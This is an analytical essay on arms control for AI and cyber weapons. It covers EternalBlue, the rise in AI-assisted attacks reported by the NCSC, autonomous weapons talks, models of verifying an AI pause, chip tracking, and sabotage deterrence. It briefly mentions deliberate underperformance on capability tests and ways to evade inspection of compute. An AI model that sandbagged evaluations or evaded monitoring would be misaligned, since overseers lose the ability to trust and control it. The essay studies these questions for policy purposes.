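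On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear arsenal with 117 small drones, released from lorries parked near Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten military aircraft, including bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded with conventional strikes, although seven months earlier it had revised its nuclear doctrine to list a massed drone attack across its border among the possible grounds for a nuclear response. Wohlstetter's warning that bombers could be destroyed at their bases now applies even to attackers without missiles. However, Ukraine spent about eighteen months preparing the operation, and Russia's submarines at sea were never in danger.

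Other episodes suggest that cheap drones can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing people would be disproportionate when no American had died. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg later found that wargame players who lost a drone escalated less than players who lost a crewed aircraft.

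A successful defence can have a similar effect. In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time, with about 170 drones and 150 missiles. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them, and Israel replied with one small strike. Dar expects the opposite when a defender is running out of interceptors, because it must then accept more risk or escalate, for instance by bombing the attacker's factories. The Iranian attack doesn't contradict this, since one night did not exhaust Israel's stocks. But Dar chose his three regions to illustrate the argument, so they cannot show how often it holds.

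Fear of a larger war has continued to restrain the nuclear powers. India and Pakistan sent large numbers of drones against each other for the first time in May 2025, and stopped after four days. About twenty Russian drones entered Poland that September. NATO aircraft shot some down, but the alliance did not retaliate against Russia. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in any of these conflicts.

The attackers in the largest of these wars did not rely on cheap drones to start them. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with tanks, aircraft and missiles, before it had many cheap drones, and Israel began bombing Iran in 2025 mainly with crewed aircraft. The record therefore supports only the conclusion that cheap strikes have made limited attacks more frequent and brought in attackers with little to lose, while the threat of nuclear or all-out war still deters governments that already had reason to fear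 it.

### One exploit, two attacks

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The US National Security Agency had an exploit called EternalBlue for a Microsoft Windows flaw that the agency had kept secret for years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a free fix a month earlier, apparently after the agency warned it about the flaw.

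On 12 May somebody used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled some 19,000 appointments. It slowed only when a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the program checked before running. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

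NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, according to American prosecutors. It used the same exploit and stole passwords, so a single unpatched computer could infect patched ones on the same network. It soon spread beyond Ukraine, even to companies in Russia. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall software on about 45,000 computers, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

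The United States had paid the fixed cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit, and two of its adversaries got copies for nothing. Meselson feared a similar outcome from research into cheap biological weapons. The agency could have reported the flaw to Microsoft at once, but it would have lost a valuable source of intelligence.

Defenders could also copy Microsoft's patch for free. It was available 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but each owner had to install it. A company that patched 99 per cent of its 1,000 computers would still have had ten open to attack, any one of which was enough to let NotPetya in.

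The American government took seven months to publicly blame North Korea and almost eight to blame Russia. It retaliated with sanctions and criminal charges against people it was unlikely to catch, and both countries continued their cyberattacks.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers combine programs built for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open AI models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. These tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

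AI had made it easier for attackers to find weaknesses, but the agency found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though their makers may change that.

This is encouraging, but good practice would have prevented most of WannaCry as well. According to the NCSC, an organisation that could once leave a forgotten password in place for years without being attacked may now have minutes to fix it. The NCSC recommends the same remedies as before, but organisations have much less time to apply them.

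Defenders also use AI to find flaws. The NCSC's chief executive pointed out that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In time this should leave fewer flaws to exploit. Until then, attackers can use each published repair to find the same flaw on computers where the repair has not yet been installed. An NCSC official expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. An attacker loses almost nothing when an attack fails, whereas a defensive program that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers does harm.

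The balance may already be shifting towards attack. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install repairs within hours, though in 2017 many had not done so after 59 days.

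### The Kalashnikovs of tomorrow

An FPV drone is cheap, but each one in flight needs a trained pilot. An autonomous weapon, which finds and attacks targets without a person choosing them, would remove that limit. One operator could launch hundreds, and defenders could no longer stop them by jamming the link to a pilot.

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, warning that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The researchers argued that every significant military power could mass-produce these weapons because, unlike nuclear weapons, they needed no costly or scarce materials. They expected the weapons to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. They also argued that a worldwide arms race was virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead with developing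 such weapons, and they called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

The letter was largely right about how cheap armed drones would become and how far they would spread, but so far it has been less accurate about autonomy. Campaigners say armed drones have already chosen and struck targets by themselves in a few cases, but widespread use has not begun, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

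Governments have discussed AI weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

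The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted negotiations on a binding treaty. Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, NPR reports. On 21 November the conference agreed that a group of experts would draft an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome.

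A binding treaty would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no physical test exists for AI systems like the one that identified banned missiles under the 1987 treaty. A drone that waits for a pilot's order may differ only in its software from one that doesn't. Its owner could replace that software in minutes, so the breakout time would be close to zero.

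The majority could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the governments that object. Campaigners against landmines did this in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits. Most countries joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia.

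## Can an agreement to limit AI outlast growth in computing power?

A trained AI model is a file. Training a leading one takes a large data centre and a skilled team, but anyone who has the file can copy it about as fast as a computer can move the data. Running each copy takes chips, so the number of copies an owner can run depends mainly on computing power.

The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and reports that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The capacity added each quarter is rising more slowly than before, by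 about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI cautions that signs of a further slowdown are not yet statistically significant.

If computing power grows 4.6-fold a year, a state able to run 100,000 agents today could run about 2.1 million in two years. The number would double every five and a half months, far more slowly than Gubrud's assemblers would but about three times as fast as the American nuclear stockpile did in the early 1950s.

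A rival that steals a trained model avoids the cost of training one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put the security of AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, and think that none of them can currently keep out a determined state. Under an arms limit, stealing a forbidden model would cut the rival's breakout time to almost nothing.

An agreement that only stopped the training of better models would still let the number of chips grow. Each party could run more copies of its existing models, and would have more computing power available if it decided to cheat.

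### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what this growth does to the response window. Two countries agree to stop improving their AI and to continue only safety research. One leads, and the other is six months behind. If the follower cheats, its monthly progress is

a + δ × gap

where a is what it achieves through its own research and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning diffusion. It fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If a stays constant, catching up takes

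T = ln(1 + δ × gap / a) / δ

Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 4 points a month. The follower gains 14 points a month at first and would catch up in about twelve and a half months, rather than the seven it would take at that initial speed, because diffusion contributes less as the gap shrinks. If its own research ran twice as fast, it would catch up in about eight months.

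Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while both countries obey the agreement. Quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme that starts a year later does its own research twice as fast. In Gan's example, the visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout the pause, but the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.61 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two.

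Whether the window is too short depends on what each side stands to gain. Gan values the agreement at 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries race. A country therefore expects to gain nothing by cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 per cent.

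Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's assumed price, that sum buys inspections that would take 18 months on average to find a secret programme. They need 6.89 months to reach a 32 per cent chance of finding one. The follower's catch-up time drops below this critical window in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

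If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. The calculation doesn't apply after that, because the pause would end before a party that cheated could catch up.

A plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have to pass this test. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as a pause could last in Gan's example without cheaper monitoring or other help.

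### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan presents the dates as consequences of chosen inputs, not as forecasts. The values assigned to cooperating, racing and cheating are illustrative, as is the cost of monitoring. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The table shows how the result changes with some of the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
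|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting a programme takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power but is still six months behind | Cannot start |
| Equal countries, six-month lead is decisive | Cannot start |
| Equal countries, 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
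| Equal countries, 18-month lead is decisive | 22.8 |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. When neither country is ahead, a country that cheats takes the lead at once, and the outcome depends on how large a lead it needs. Gan measures the required lead as the progress a programme makes in its first 6, 12 or 18 months at full speed.

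The assumed six-month doubling time for computing power is shorter than the roughly nine months implied by Epoch AI's recent figure of 2.6-fold growth a year. Using nine months in Gan's formula for equal countries, and treating a 12-month lead as decisive, moves the last date from month 12.4 to about month 17, so slower growth delays the problem but does not remove it.

Deterrence in this model also offers limited protection, because a government that cheats despite a 32 per cent chance of discovery succeeds about two times in three. To cut its chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. That spending covers only resources and leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

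On the other hand, being overtaken may not be decisive, though Gan treats it as such. In the same example, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months while its rival cheated would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it has far more computing power. The rival's temporary lead matters only if the rival can use it while it lasts.

The threat to restart may not be believable either. If a race were as dangerous as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent, a leader that discovered cheating would do better to stay paused than to race. A rival that knew this would have no reason to fear being caught. In that case, cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and it ends after 10.4 months.

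### Caps on computing power

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects such AI to threaten human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that

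- banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took;
- approved and monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations;
- located existing AI chips, tracked new ones and kept any group of more than 16 H100s (a leading chip of 2023), or their equivalent, in monitored buildings;
- banned research that would make general AI more capable or help cheats evade inspection.

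Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them working at half that speed would need about four years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. Inspectors would therefore have plenty of time, at first, to find a small hidden cluster.

An open breakout would be much faster. In September 2024 the largest data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. A government that expelled the inspectors from such a site could pass the limit in under six hours and reach a hundred times that amount in 23 days. Preparing a new model takes longer than the final training run, but a government could do much of that work beforehand.

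Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection. They estimate that if the coalition scrapped the chips and the plants that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their treaty instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and it relies on monitoring and a willingness to enforce it. But tracking chips does not stop factories from making more, so the growth in computing power that Gan describes would continue. A ceiling on the total number of chips in data centres would stop the part of that growth that comes from adding chips.

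Better software is the other way to get around a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the sixteen hidden chips could do in less than two months what would have taken them four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by about a factor of seven, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

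The coalition could lower its thresholds to keep up, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That is a small number to watch in an open society, but it may be too many in a closed one. The Soviet biological programme was about as large and stayed hidden for years.

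### Chips that enforce the limit

Governments could build the rules into AI chips instead of inspecting how people use them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a security processor, sealed in with each chip, that could report the chip's activity or block forbidden jobs. The rules would still apply to smuggled chips, so anyone trying to break the agreement would first have to defeat the device or find chips without one.

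The processor could also enforce a mutual veto. Each chip would need a regularly renewed licence to keep running, and each bloc of countries could withhold it from the others. This would shorten the response to cheating more than any other remedy. If licences lasted a week, a government that discovered cheating could shut down the cheat's registered chips within a week, without building or bombing anything. A government could also use this power in an unrelated trade dispute, so others have a reason to refuse the arrangement.

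Rivals would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the chip stopping if the two disagreed. They would also test a sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one of them. But a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model, and the chance of testing that device would be only one in a thousand.

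Chips already in use have no such processor. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip had one, today's chips would provide only about 15 per cent of total capacity in two years. Scher and colleagues object that the number of uncontrolled chips matters, not their share of the total. A stock large enough to train a dangerous model remains large enough however many safe chips are added elsewhere, and better software makes it more useful each year.

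In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the same "dead zone" for arms control as cyber weapons. They suggest that a cartel of leading states and companies require military AI to use distinct hardware or carry a detectable mark. Inspectors could then check military systems without searching the whole civilian economy. This would help with governments that want recognition for their restraint, but a government running a secret programme could leave out the mark.

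### Agreeing in advance how to stop

A short enough pause needs little monitoring. If Gan's two countries agreed to stop for less than 12 months, the leader would restart before a cheating follower could catch up. The leader would lose this protection if they renewed the pause without checking for cheating, because a secret programme could continue into the second term.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt only with members that wanted to leave early. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely resume. A date is easy to verify, but companies confident that the limit would lapse could spend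 the period preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with its judgment and companies would lobby it.

Finke suggests four months' notice for early withdrawal, because the fastest builders have taken about four months to finish a large data centre. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to compete and started building one, members would still have time to leave and stay ahead.

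The same four months would also give members warning of each other's departure, but only if the departing member kept its promise. A member that already had monitored data centres could restart on the day it gave notice without building anything, and Finke assumes that in most cases the only real penalty would be damage to its reputation. An exit clause works best with hardware that keeps the old limit in force until the notice expires.

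### The threat to sabotage a rival

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that major powers could restrain each other without a treaty. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could covertly sabotage the project, launch a cyberattack on it or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They argued that if every power expected its rivals to respond this way, none would try to build superintelligence. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

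Responding to a violation with sabotage might take only days, rather than the months it takes to restart a research programme. But sabotage would not speed up detection, and it would give every government a reason to hide and scatter its computers, much as the bombing of Iran made its uranium harder to find.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this kind of deterrence deserves study but would probably be temporary. Once better software and chips let a country train advanced AI without relying on a few enormous data centres, its rivals would have no obvious target. Companies may also use AI to secure their networks. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would remain, and a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project could start a war with a nuclear power. The threat also works only if the rival believes it, and a leader who doubts that superintelligence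 is close, or that others fear it, will see no reason to expect an attack.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that a lead of several months in AI might be valuable enough to provoke strikes on AI infrastructure. They add that nobody knows how a government would react to such a strike, because states have not stated their limits.

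James Fearon, the author of the bargaining theory of war, doubts that a lead would be worth that much. In a chapter in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe's, he argues that even very advanced AI could not give a state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attack would be extremely complex and impossible to rehearse, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion, and a country that cheated would need a much longer lead to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's example of equal countries, raising the decisive lead from 12 to 18 months extends cooperation by more than ten months. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that governments act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly expects to lose the nuclear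 deterrent may still attack.

### The case against a limit

The most common objection is that a country that stops alone will lose its lead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, and Epoch AI finds that the best freely downloadable model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails the best closed models by six or seven months in cyber skills. Gan's estimate is longer, at 12 months, because diffusion from the leader to its rivals fades once the leader stops.

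Within that period, a pause by one country can do almost as much good as a joint one. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and 27 per cent if both pause. These figures generously assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

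Domestic rules can even raise the global risk. In the simulation, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI, but it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower catches up, and the global risk rises from 80 to 97 per cent.

Software progress gives opponents a second argument. If the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a limit on chips restrains the companies that obey it while everyone else needs less and less computing power to reach the forbidden ability. Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly. The same trend is also a reason not to wait, because a limit will be harder to verify once a dangerous model fits on fewer chips.

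AI can also strengthen defence, so a pause might leave hospitals and power companies less well protected than they could have been. In June and September 2026, polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident. This suggests that better models had not yet put ordinary users in noticeably more danger, though the second poll came before most of the rise in attacks that Britain reported that autumn. Scher and colleagues reply that even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have the advantage while old systems are still being repaired. Their treaty would let defenders keep using existing models but deny them better ones, which matters most if an enemy is cheating.

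In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race*, Sarah Kreps objects that slowing down could prolong the most dangerous period, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, answers that companies under competitive pressure are already cutting corners on safety. Rivals in a race also have strong reason to avoid the openness Kreps wants.

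### The proposals of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies were asking for limits. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily to act on them (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

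*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Evaluators inside a company could notice a forbidden project within days, much faster than satellites or spies, but only in countries that admitted them. A speed limit on self-improvement would lengthen breakout time if it held, because AI that speeds up its own research is the most likely way for a small lead to become a large one. It may already be late for such a limit. Epoch AI found in October that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month.

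In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. A week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

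A limit on what a model can do would cover gains from better software, which a limit on chips can miss. But someone has to hand over the model for testing, so the tests would show whether a declared model was within the limit and would not help find hidden ones. This kind of limit therefore could not replace chip tracking. Aarne and Petrie add that it is hard to design tests of ability that prevent a developer from getting a low score on purpose.

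These proposals mainly concern companies that agree to take part. Amodei set a stricter condition for rival governments, saying on 6 December that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the freeze would also have to be verifiable.

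Governments can work on verification before China agrees to anything. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement last almost 13 months longer. It can also make an agreement possible between countries that would otherwise be too closely matched to start one. The United States could begin by testing chip tracking and inspection methods in its own data centres.
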